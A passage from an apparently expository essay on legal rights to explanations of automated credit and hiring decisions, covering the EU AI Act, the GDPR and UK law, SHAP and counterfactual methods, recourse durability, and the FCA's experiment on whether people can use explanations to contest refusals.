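The second and more serious obstacle is the amended Article 111(2), under which the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems placed on the market before the new date only if the design changes significantly on or after that date. "Operators" includes deployers, so this appears to exempt every Annex III system in use today, even from Article 86. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest.

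An affected person could reply that the exemption had a different purpose. The recitals justify it by the time providers need, and they discuss certification and design changes. They justify the postponement by delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Neither reason has much to do with telling someone what part a system played in a decision. The argument is reasonable, but the wording of Article 111(2) is against it.

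Law firms' summaries don't resolve the question. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* advises companies to check each obligation separately rather than assume a blanket postponement. Reed Smith's list of what applies from 2 August 2026 leaves out Article 86. A deployer that gets a request now would be wise to answer it, because the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive may require it to disclose the same facts anyway.

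### What the deployer needs from the provider

A bank or employer can explain a purchased system only if its provider supplies enough information. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions covering the system's purpose, capabilities and limits, and how to interpret its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system interpret its output correctly, guard against trusting it too readily, and disregard or override it.

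These articles concern the people operating a system, so a refused applicant can't use them to demand an explanation. They are also among the postponed rules, so for now a deployer may receive a request under Article 86 before the system's provider has to supply the instructions needed to answer it. The deployer must therefore secure those instructions by contract. From August 2028, the articles will also apply to many medical devices, which have their own explanation rules.

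### The British rules

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. The new articles remove the general prohibition on solely automated decisions but keep strict limits on those that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

An organisation may now take other significant decisions by purely automated means if it has safeguards that give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act doesn't specify what the information must contain. The separate right to meaningful information about the logic involved still applies.

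A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. In judging this, the organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. A lending decision should therefore still count as solely automated if the loan officer always follows the score. The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

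British courts may take account of the two CJEU judgments but don't have to follow them. Britain has no equivalent of Article 86 or of the new consumer credit right, so a borrower refused credit by a person who considered a score has a weaker claim to an explanation in Britain than in the EU. A lender operating in both places could use the EU standard for all its customers. Police forces follow separate data protection rules.

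### What an attribution can contribute

A list of Shapley values meets only part of what these laws require. Under the 2025 judgment, the applicant must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and attributions are a poor way to show this. Some versions of SHAP assign nonzero values to inputs that the model ignores. Comparing the applicant with a fixed reference person prevents that error, but if the two have the same income, income gets a value of zero even if the model relies on it heavily. A notice that lists only the top four factors leaves out the rest. The controller should take the list of data from its own records and use attributions only to show which items mattered most.

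The explanation must also describe the procedure. An applicant who learns that late payments added 1.9 to her log-odds of default still doesn't know where the record of late payments came from, what cutoff the lender applied or whether anyone reviewed the result. A log-odds figure also isn't plain language. If a formula is too hard for most people to use, a table of forty Shapley values probably is too.

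Attributions also don't provide the one form of explanation that the judges suggested, because they don't reliably show how changing the data would affect the result. To provide it, the controller has to run the model again with changed data or search for a counterfactual explanation.

The Consumer Credit Directive and Article 86 also require the lender or deployer to explain how the output affected the decision. If the lender automatically refuses every application that scores above a cutoff, it can explain this in one sentence. Otherwise it needs a record of the loan officer's reasoning.

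### Scoring ten methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to measure how well explanation methods fit the AI Act. They selected ten methods, each cited in at least ten of 30 surveys that together covered more than 100 methods. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness (which includes stability) and complexity.

A legal expert on the research team worked out which properties each provision requires of an explanation. Under Article 86, an explanation must include the relevant factors and leave out irrelevant ones. It must also be stable, short and, to some extent, hard to manipulate. The team excluded any method that can't explain an individual decision after it has been made.

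A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partial one 0.5. The score for each group is the weighted average of its marks, divided by 5. Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, received 1 for stability and 3 for resistance to manipulation, so its robustness score is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5 = 1.67, or 0.33 after division by 5. The overall score is the plain average of the three groups. Applying this formula to the published marks gives the following results for Article 86:

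| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Shortness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules selected with the help of SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactual explanations) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranked first because it got the maximum score for faithfulness and lost few points on other criteria. It also scored highest for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for the technical documentation that Article 11 requires (0.76), where RuleSHAP was close behind at 0.73. Sovrano and colleagues suggest keeping SHAP results in the technical file and giving readers simpler rules or decision trees.

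The marks are expert judgements based on the literature. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers then changed every one. The researchers say that the marks are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods and that the overall scores do not prove compliance. They also say that SHAP earns full marks for faithfulness only when its values are computed exactly, but many practical tools approximate them.

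The ranking held when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but it is more sensitive to the marks. SHAP received 5 for not listing irrelevant factors, which seems too high because some versions of SHAP give credit to inputs the model doesn't use. Reducing that mark to 3 would leave SHAP in first place with 0.73, but reducing it to 1 would lower its score to 0.67, just behind Anchors.

The ranking of SHAP above LIME agrees with the Stanford tests on complex credit models, so it probably holds for lending. But the scores don't measure whether a method explains the system's role in the decision, which is half of what Article 86 requires. None of the ten methods explains that role, and a deployer could easily take a score of 0.80 to mean that a method satisfies the article.

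### Description or justification

Górski thinks that any attempt to match such methods to the law starts from the wrong idea of an explanation. Philosophers of science distinguish how someone reaches a conclusion from how they justify it, and Górski applies this distinction to legal decisions. A judgment has to give reasons based on the facts and the law, but it doesn't have to describe the judge's brain activity or mood. A judge can't justify a ruling just by saying that an expert witness decided the matter, and by the same argument a bank should have to do more than cite a score. Górski thinks developers can use technical explanations to understand how a model behaves, but that sending these explanations to consumers only appears transparent and gives consumers nothing they can use.

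This has some legal support. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. It also requires them to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate financial information that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. A lender can't show that a factor was relevant just by reporting its Shapley value. Under guidelines that the European Data Protection Board endorses, controllers should explain why the categories of data are pertinent, and Górski reports that Berlin's data protection authority already expects them to justify their decisions.

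The case for requiring a justification of the decision instead of a description of how it was made is weak. The CJEU requires controllers to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", which is a matter of fact about what the system did. It also quotes guidance that allows a controller to give "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in reaching the decision, so describing the criteria may sometimes be enough.

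The comparison with judges also fails because a judge's ruling rests on its stated reasons, so an appeal court can overturn it if those reasons are bad. A lender that uses a model to refuse a loan can write a persuasive justification afterwards that had no influence on the result. If the applicant refutes it, the model's output will stay the same. Górski suggests that language models could draft these justifications, with logical rules to limit invented facts. Language models would also make it easy to produce convincing reasons that don't match the score.

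CK's case shows why the description has to come first. "Equal weighting" sounded fair, and the agency's account made her look like a good customer. She needed to know how the assessment had actually used her data before she could contest whether that justified denying her a €10 phone contract.

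## Telling a person what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation comes close to what the European court suggested. A lender might write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $10,000 more. That describes only how the model would have treated a different application on the day of the refusal. Most applicants will read it as advice on how to get the loan, but it can be true even if following it doesn't get them approved.

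### Searching for the nearest approval

The search looks for the nearest altered record that the model would approve. Written out in full, the distance that Wachter and colleagues suggest is

$$d(x,c)=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-c_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where *x*<sub>k</sub> is the applicant's value on input *k* and *c*<sub>k</sub> is the altered value. MAD is the median absolute deviation. To get it, find the median of the input in the population, work out how far each person is from that median, and take the median of those distances.

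The division greatly affects which changes the search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam (LSAT) score. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. With unscaled squared distances, the search produced a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have, and an LSAT score of 20.6. With the formula above, the grade average stayed the same and the LSAT score rose to 34.9.

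The program also proposed meaningless values for race, such as −0.4 for an input that could only be 0 or 1. The researchers fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the result closer to the student's actual data. For the Black students in their examples, this counterfactual changed their race to white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the prediction was independent of race, because it reveals only some of the inputs that matter.

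A search meant to produce advice needs limits on what it may change. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives examples for lending: age is fixed, the number of late payments must be a whole number, and a longer account history must come with a higher age. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing recourse methods, fixes sex and age group in its credit data and lets financial behaviour vary.

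### Producing several alternatives

The nearest approval may be out of reach for a particular applicant, so it helps to offer a choice. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points, which often lead to different answers. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, a program that searches for *k* alternatives together by minimising

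$$\frac1k\sum_{i}\text{loss}\bigl(f(c_i)\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det K,\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}$$

The loss penalises alternatives that the model would still refuse, and falls to zero once an alternative clears the threshold by a small margin. The middle term penalises distance from the applicant. The determinant of *K* rewards alternatives that differ from one another. For two alternatives, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + *d*)², where *d* is the distance between them, so it is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if they are 1 apart.

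DiCE lets users hold an input constant, restrict its range or give it more weight if it is hard to change. After the search, it can undo small changes to numerical inputs, as long as the result stays favourable.

On four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's alternatives changed the model's result, even when Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten at once. However, more varied alternatives were further from the original input. Some were also bad advice. For one woman whom a model expected to earn no more than $50,000, several alternatives included getting married, probably because married people in the data earned more.

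### One refusal, two answers

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and time in the current job. It gives two points for every $1,000 of annual income and one point for every month in the job, and the lender approves loans at 120 points. An applicant earns $40,000 and has been in her job for 20 months, so she scores 100. She would have been approved with another $10,000 of income or another 20 months in the job.

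Suppose the MAD is $10,000 for income and 20 months for time in the job. Both changes then have a distance of 1, so neither is nearer, and the lender could truthfully send either. A mixture such as $5,000 and 10 months also has a distance of 1. But if other applicants' incomes vary more or less than this, the tie disappears:

| MAD of income | Distance of earning $10,000 more | Distance of staying 20 more months | Nearest change |
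|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 2 | 1 | Stay in the job |
| $10,000 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| $20,000 | 0.5 | 1 | Earn more |

The applicant, the model and the threshold are the same in every row. The advice she receives depends on how much other people's incomes vary, which doesn't affect whether she could more easily find $10,000 or wait 20 months.

### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that a common scale based on the training data treats two changes as equal when they are equally common, while applicants care about the money, time and effort each change would take, which vary from person to person. A lender could tailor its advice if it knew about an applicant's health, family and career plans, but collecting that information to give her more control over her life would invade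 her privacy.

The same paper questions whether a change in an input corresponds to anything a person can do. "Increase income" could mean asking for a raise, working longer hours or finding another job, and these have different side effects. Suppose the applicant in the example finds a job that pays $52,000. She beats the income target, but her time in the job drops to zero and her score is only 104. If she instead stays for a year and gets a $4,000 raise, she scores 120 and qualifies, although she meets neither target. The usual counterfactual assumes that she can change one input and hold the rest constant. If the letter mentions only income, she can't tell from it that changing jobs could hurt her.

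The direction of a suggested change can also mislead. With a complex model, going further than the advice may undo its effect. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99% of their available credit who would have qualified at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant earned 4,100 a month and, if only income changed, would have qualified only by earning at least 581 less. Lenders can prevent this by requiring each input to affect the score in only one direction.

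Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender sets an interest rate as well as deciding whether to lend. The changes that would get an applicant a loan at a high rate may differ from those that would get her a low rate, and a lender could base its advice on whichever loan is most profitable.

### Changing the score without changing the risk

Suppose an applicant is advised to use less of her card limit, and she pays off the card with money borrowed from her brother. Her utilisation falls and her score improves, but she owes as much as before. The advice has worked for her, at least for now, but the lender has approved a borrower who is no safer.

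*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) explains this by separating causes from effects. In its example, a company screens applicants for programming jobs with a model that has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Studying for the degree makes people better programmers, so it is a cause of being qualified. GitHub activity is an effect, and a rejected applicant can fake it with a tool that posts something every day. If many applicants do this, activity will no longer indicate skill, and the retrained model may reject the people who followed the advice.

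The researchers simulated this in five artificial settings and one based on real college data. In the college setting, the acceptance rate of people who had followed standard counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80% after the model was refitted to data that included them. In every setting, the acceptance rate held for people who followed advice aimed at making them more qualified, which changed only causes.

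König and colleagues deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the 80% shows how badly standard advice can fail but doesn't measure how often it fails in practice. Their safer method also needs a causal model, which lenders rarely have. Even advice to change causes can fail in theory. In one constructed case, people who earned a degree because they had been rejected were less able on average than earlier graduates, and the refitted model then rejected everyone with their new profile. Still, lenders don't need a causal model to drop advice that obviously leaves the risk unchanged.

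### How long the advice lasts

Recourse can fail after a model is retrained, even if nobody tries to manipulate the score. Recent measurements don't give a single rate for how often it still works, because that depends on the data, the method and the kind of update.

In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) report the largest test, with 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets, including three about credit. In each experiment, they trained a model on half of the data, generated advice for the people it rejected and assumed that everyone followed it exactly. They then trained 100 candidate replacements on the other half, kept those that performed about equally well, and measured how much of the advice still worked. The share ranged from almost none to all.

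All three methods tested were "robust", meaning that they recommend larger changes so that the advice still holds after the model is updated. Stricter settings usually made the advice last longer. But they also pushed people towards the typical profile of those with good outcomes, which tends to be the majority group's profile, and usually made the burden of following the advice more unequal between groups.

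Ganesh and colleagues would share that burden with the lender, which often trains several candidate models anyway and could pick the one that keeps the most old advice valid. If one person's advice has a probability *p* of staying valid under a randomly chosen replacement, the chance that it stays valid under at least one of *k* replacements is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* = 0.5 and three candidates, that is 87.5%. The real gain is smaller because a lender has to use one model for everybody. In the experiments, choosing among ten candidates helped most where a moderate share of the advice had stayed valid, and hardly at all where almost none had.

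A lender should be careful with vendors' promises of robustness. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compares six robust methods and two ordinary ones under eight kinds of model change, on four datasets. The ranking of the methods depended on the kind of change, and guarantees against small adjustments to a model's internal numbers did little to predict whether advice would survive retraining. A method can also score well by giving advice to fewer people or recommending more demanding changes. According to *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026), even compressing a model to reduce the computing power it needs can invalidate advice.

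Advice can also stop working even if the model stays the same, because the applicant's circumstances change. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulation with trends added to loan data. Advice of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed worked for 92% of applicants at step 50, 46% at step 60 and 13% at step 100. A method that forecast the trends still worked for 72% at step 100, but its results varied widely between runs.

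Wachter and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy, in which the lender either keeps the old model for the person it advised or promises by contract to approve her if she meets the stated terms by a certain date. This seems fairer than asking every applicant to overshoot. It would also give the lender a reason to recommend only changes that really lower the risk, since it would have to make the loan.

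### Counterfactuals and principal reasons

The principal reasons in a US notice are the factors that counted against the applicant, whereas a counterfactual describes a change that would have been enough to get a different result. Barocas and colleagues associate principal reasons with justifying a decision and counterfactuals with practical guidance.

In the loan example, a counterfactual and the principal reasons for refusal can name different factors. Suppose the applicants who barely passed earned $55,000 on average and had been in their jobs for an average of 14 months. They averaged 110 points for income, against the refused applicant's 80, and 14 points for time in the job, against her 20. Under the first of the CFPB's two example methods, income is the only principal reason for her refusal. Yet one of the two equally near counterfactuals is staying in her job for 20 more months. A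 lender that gave her only that counterfactual would name a factor on which she did better than the comparison group and omit income, on which she did worse. A counterfactual therefore can't safely replace the list of reasons in an adverse action notice.

Nor can the list replace advice. Cheon and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data about home equity credit and examined everyone it refused:

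| What it would take to get approved | Share of refused applicants |
|---|---|
| Changing one input | 41.0% |
| Changing two or more inputs together | 36.8% |
| No permitted change would be enough | 22.2% |

They then listed each person's four largest SHAP values, as many lenders do. Only 22.7% of these lists included an input that could reverse the refusal by itself. For LIME, the figure was 7.3%. Even the best possible lists would have included such an input for at most 41% of people. Removing inputs that nobody can change raised the SHAP figure to 29.7%.

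Cheon and colleagues propose ranking inputs by responsiveness instead, the share of possible changes to an input that would lead to approval. If an applicant with three loans could reduce them to two, one or none, and two of those changes would get her approved, her number of loans scores 2/3. When no input scores above zero, they would warn people who need to change several inputs together, and withhold explanations from those who cannot qualify at all.

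A US lender can't give advice on how to qualify in place of its reasons for a refusal, because it owes every applicant it refuses the actual reasons. Applicants with no way to qualify may need those reasons most. If a refusal depended on something they can't change, advice about income would hide that and could leave them believing the result was within their control. The best solution is probably to send the principal reasons and add any advice separately, labelled as advice and with an expiry date.

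### How far this meets the European court's suggestion

Wachter and colleagues' 2017 definition closely fits the court's suggestion. It refers to a change in the score, so a credit agency can also use it when it doesn't know its client's cutoff.

However, the judgment also requires an account of the procedure and the data used. The applicant in the example couldn't tell from a sentence about income that her time in the job mattered. Wachter and colleagues saw it as an advantage that counterfactuals don't convey a system's logic, but they believed at the time that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation.

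Limiting the search to inputs a person can change makes sense for recourse, but the court wanted people to be able to contest decisions. Someone who lost a loan because of her age needs to know that age was the reason, even though she can't change it. A lender answering a GDPR request should therefore vary the fixed inputs as well, and show the effect of changing each important input in both directions. Barocas and colleagues warn that outsiders could use many such answers to reconstruct the model. A lender that objects for this reason would have to use the court's procedure for trade secrets.

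For someone in CK's position, one counterfactual probably wouldn't be enough. A handful of variations, a list of the data used and a short account of the scoring procedure would together be much more likely to suffice.

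## Testing whether people can use an explanation to contest a decision

An applicant who has been wrongly refused credit has to spot the mistake, say what it is and persuade the lender to reverse its decision. A notice can describe the model accurately without helping her do any of this. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has tested the first two steps on a large number of people.

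### The FCA's experiment

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed them all the same five credit card applications. Each application came with a profile and a message from the lender giving its decision and an explanation. Participants had to treat the profile as their own and as true, then accept or challenge the decision. They knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers.

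The algorithm was a small decision tree that predicted whether someone would miss a payment within 12 months. It was right about two applicants, one accepted and one refused. The other three were wrong refusals:

- **Wrong data.** The lender's message listed a debt collection account that was not in the applicant's profile.
- **Overreliance on one input.** The applicant did have a debt collection account, and the tree refused her for that alone, despite an income of £180,000.
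- **Relevant input ignored.** The applicant had one late payment and was using 80% of her credit limit. The tree took no account of her income of £280,000.

Participants could find the first error by comparing the message with the profile. The other two were flaws in the tree's logic, so participants had to judge for themselves whether the refusal made sense.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The control group got a "data-centric" explanation, which listed all six inputs the lender held, where each came from and its average for past applicants, but not which inputs had mattered. The "features-based" explanation, the closest of the four to a US notice of principal reasons, listed only the inputs the tree had used, with their importance and direction. A third version added sources and averages to the features-based list, and a fourth also gave the exact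 rule the tree had applied.

The table gives the share of correct judgements in the control group and the difference from it, in percentage points, for the other three:

| | Data-centric (control) | Features-based | Combination | Combination with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
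| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Overreliance on one input | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant input ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt better informed but were worse at spotting its flaws. In the control group, 62% said they had enough information, and the share was 12 to 16 percentage points higher in the other groups. People in those groups were also 4 to 6 points more likely to feel confident about disagreeing with a wrong decision. A lender that only asked customers which notice they liked could easily have chosen one that made them worse at spotting flaws.

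### Why the same notice helped with one error and hindered with another

FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces every message. The features-based messages for the wrong-data and overreliance cases are identical, listing one debt collection account as the most important input and saying that it made approval less likely. In the wrong-data case, this directs the applicant to the mistake. In the overreliance case, the information is correct, but the message omits the applicant's £180,000 income, which counts in her favour. The control group's message showed that income next to an average of £43,166.

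Belton and colleagues suggest two explanations. A wrong entry may be easier to spot in a shorter list, and people who learn how an algorithm decides may check whether it followed its own logic but forget to ask whether that logic is any good. The results for the rule support the second explanation. Adding it to an otherwise identical message lowered correct challenges by 12 points in the overreliance case, 5 points when the tree ignored a relevant input and 2 points when the data were wrong. In the overreliance case, the rule was to reject anyone with a debt collection account, and the applicant had one, so the tree had applied its rule correctly. However, the researchers did not design the experiment to identify the cause, and the features-based message differed from the control in several ways.

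The lender's message also told applicants that the lender would reconsider only if they gave a valid reason. The annex reports how many of the people who challenged a wrong decision also picked the right reason from a list, which can be combined with the challenge rate. With wrong data, about 64% of the control group both challenged the decision and named the error, against about 75% of the features-based group. When the tree ignored a relevant input, the shares were about 31% and 16%. The features-based notice therefore helped people identify wrong data much more than the two-point difference suggests, but it roughly halved the share who could identify what was wrong with the logic. Few people in any group named overreliance correctly, but most of the others chose "failure to consider relevant features", which is nearly the same complaint.

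A notice that listed all the data and marked the items that affected the decision might do well on both kinds of error. The experiment didn't test one, because the combined versions left out the inputs the tree had not used.

### What an online experiment cannot show

Participants had a correct profile in front of them, while a real applicant has to know what her records should contain. Three of the five decisions were wrong, probably a far higher share than at a real lender, and the warning about mistakes made people more alert to them. Nobody in the study was refused a real loan, gathered evidence or argued with a lender. Every group received an explanation, so the results can't show that any of the four explanations was better than none.

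In the two logic-error cases, the researchers classed the tree's decision as wrong because it differed from their own prediction. A sensible lender might agree with the tree and refuse someone who earns £280,000 but has paid late and is using most of her credit limit. A notice that simply made people suspicious would also lead them to judge the three wrong refusals correctly. The control group's 94% on the correct refusal is evidence against this, but that case was easy because the applicant had four debt collection accounts and was using 96% of her limit.

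Telling people what role a system played in a decision, as a duty to explain that role would require, does not guarantee that they will take it in. The message said that the algorithm only flagged risky applications for staff to look at, but when asked how the decision was made, at most 46% of any group chose the correct description. That figure probably understates how many understood that a human was involved, because one of the wrong answers also mentioned manual review.

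### What readers add for themselves

People also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit card limit decision. Four thought a SHAP chart showed which way to change an input. One reasoned that because three inputs had counted against the applicant, their values must be too low. Seven assumed the inputs in a counterfactual were the ones that had mattered most, which could lead someone to contest the wrong point.

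Showing people several explanations side by side didn't reliably help. They tended to settle on one they liked and use the others to confirm what they already thought.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 316 people, in which the correct answer to six of the ten test questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw only a SHAP chart and a short note got 68% of the answerable questions right but 49% of all ten, which implies about 37% on the unanswerable ones. A second group practised with a chatbot that told them when the chart couldn't answer their question and why, then took the test without it and got 62% of all questions right. A third group did the same, but their chatbot also supplied an explanation that could answer the question, and they got 76%.

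Both chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the first group, so some of their improvement may come from practice, but practice can't explain the gap between the two chatbots. The easiest lesson to apply to a printed notice is to state what it leaves out, for example, "This list does not show how much any change would improve your result."

In a loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people understood counterfactuals less well than feature-based explanations, though twelve participants complained that the feature-based ones gave no reasoning behind the rules. Other studies measure which explanations people prefer. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants pick the more useful of two pieces of feedback from a bank in 32 scenarios. The FCA's results suggest that such choices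 may be a poor guide to who could spot an error.

### Four levels of contestability

Suppose an applicant reads her explanation correctly and finds something odd in it. Is that a reason for the lender to reverse its decision? Freiesleben and colleagues judge this by the lender's own standards, meaning its aim of lending to people who will repay and the risk of error it accepted with its threshold. They distinguish four levels, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

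| Level | What is wrong | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about the person: she would have repaid | Evidence the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision differs from what her true data and the true probabilities warrant | Wrong input values, or conflicting predictions from equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model would decide wrongly about someone with similar data | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with a sound intuition |
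| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone with similar data, even if the decision is right | A LIME result that conflicts with a sound intuition |

An applicant may be right that she would have repaid the loan (the first level) but still fail to show that the lender should have approved her on the data it had (the second level). Suppose 30% of people with her data default, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20%. Refusing her is then epistemically correct, even if she is one of the 70% who would have repaid.

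The two lowest levels are weak grounds for contesting a decision because almost every model makes errors. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that explanations combined with sound intuitions can reach these levels, and use a simple example of a lender to show why they may not reach the higher levels. Each applicant has one input, *x*, between 0 and 1, which is also her true probability of repaying. The lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. Its model estimates the probability as 2*x* up to the midpoint and 2 − 2*x* after it, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75 when it should approve everyone above 0.5.

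- **Counterfactual.** An applicant at 0.20 is refused and learns that she would have been approved at 0.26. She objects that such similar people should get the same answer. She is right, but the mistake is the approval at 0.26. Both should be refused.
- **LIME.** For an applicant at 0.60, LIME correctly reports that a higher *x* lowers the estimate. That contradicts the sound intuition that a higher *x* is better. The model's estimates near her are indeed wrong: at 0.55 it gives 0.90. But it approves everyone within 0.1 of her, and all of them should be approved.
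- **Anchors.** For an applicant at 0.55, Anchors gives the rule "approve between 0.25 and 0.75". This conflicts with a sound reason for refusing anyone below 0.5, and the model does wrongly approve people at 0.49. Her own approval is still correct.

The argument about Anchors holds only because the reason for refusal does not cover the applicant. If a refused applicant met a truly sufficient reason for approval, her refusal would be wrong, whatever rule Anchors produced. In practice, such reasons have exceptions. For example, a very high salary may seem enough for a loan, but the applicant may also have large debts.

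The problem also arises with real data. On a German credit dataset, Freiesleben and colleagues found a refused applicant whom a decision tree would have approved if she had asked to borrow 1,382 instead of 1,344. They had deliberately let the tree grow without limits, so this is an extreme case. The counterfactual doesn't show whether the refusal or the approval is the mistake.

### Three kinds of evidence for reversing a decision

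**Conflicting predictions.** Suppose a lender could have chosen any of 100 equally good models, of which 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her. If she deserves approval, 70 are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, 30 are. In general,

$$P(\text{wrong})\ \ge\ \min(\text{share approving},\ \text{share refusing})$$

so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. The lender has to draw the models at random from those it could reasonably have used, without looking at her data. Otherwise it could pick ones that agree.

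This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 30% applies to a model picked before anyone knows its decision, so it doesn't mean that a refusal already made has a 30% chance of being wrong. Models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. The split is a good reason for a human to review the decision, but it hardly justifies reversal by itself unless most of the models would have approved her. If two models refuse her for different reasons, that gives her no ground for reversal on this account, because only conflicting decisions count.

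An input value may be wrong, for instance because a public record belongs to someone else with the same name. If the applicant proves the error and the model approves her on the corrected data, the lender can defend its refusal only by doubting its own model. In the FCA's wrong-data case, for example, the applicant's data without the false debt collection account were the same as those of the person whom the tree correctly accepted. To find such errors, applicants need to see the data used about them. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let them run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

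One ground for contesting a decision is that it neglected overriding evidence. A student whom software accuses of cheating may have drafts, handwritten notes and a version history that prove otherwise. The software may have correctly judged the data it had, but that data was incomplete. Freiesleben and colleagues argue from a theorem that an ideal predictor with more information makes no more wrong decisions on average. As they state it, this holds only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20%, and every applicant's risk appears to be 15%. It approves them all and is wrong in 15% of cases. If new information splits them into equal groups with risks of 5% and 25%, it refuses the second group, most of whom would have repaid, and is now wrong in 40% of cases. However, the expected cost of errors cannot rise if the lender's threshold correctly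 reflects how much worse a default is than a lost customer, and that is enough to support their recommendation.

In practice, a lender rarely has a model for whatever evidence an applicant sends in, so the applicant has to explain why it changes her chances of repaying, and the two sides end up negotiating. Freiesleben and colleagues think lenders should be most open to negotiating when the model is inaccurate or the case is uncertain. They also think the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence.

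### When a counterfactual can be enough

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) sets a lower standard, counting a decision as contestable once the person can show a serious possibility of error. It distinguishes evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision, then examines which errors a counterfactual explanation would reveal.

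A counterfactual explanation can reveal discrimination if it changes the right input. For example, "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough to contest a rejection. Kyle Behm's case is harder. He had bipolar disorder, and employers turned him down for low-skilled jobs after personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his condition had lowered the score and had little to do with how well he could do the job.

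A model may also apply a pattern to someone it doesn't fit. In an invented example, a model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the prediction is based on his vegan diet. Vegan diets can lead to iron deficiency, but Yaojun has thalassemia, and people with thalassemia tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual helps him only because he knows he has the condition and how it affects iron levels.

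Counterfactuals are a poor way to find wrong data. Aisha, another invented applicant, is refused a mortgage because the bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. If the bank told her what ratio would have been low enough, she would notice the error, because her actual ratio is already lower. But the bank might send her a counterfactual about something else. The bank could more simply show her the record and ask whether it is right.

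The bank's choice matters even more when the bank would rather not be challenged. Someone might be refused only because of a combination of characteristics. For example, she might still have been refused if she were white or if she were a man, but accepted if she were a white man. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check. Huang and Grote would therefore let people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the field and the model. They accept that this is expensive and that the number of questions has to be limited to protect the model and other people's data.

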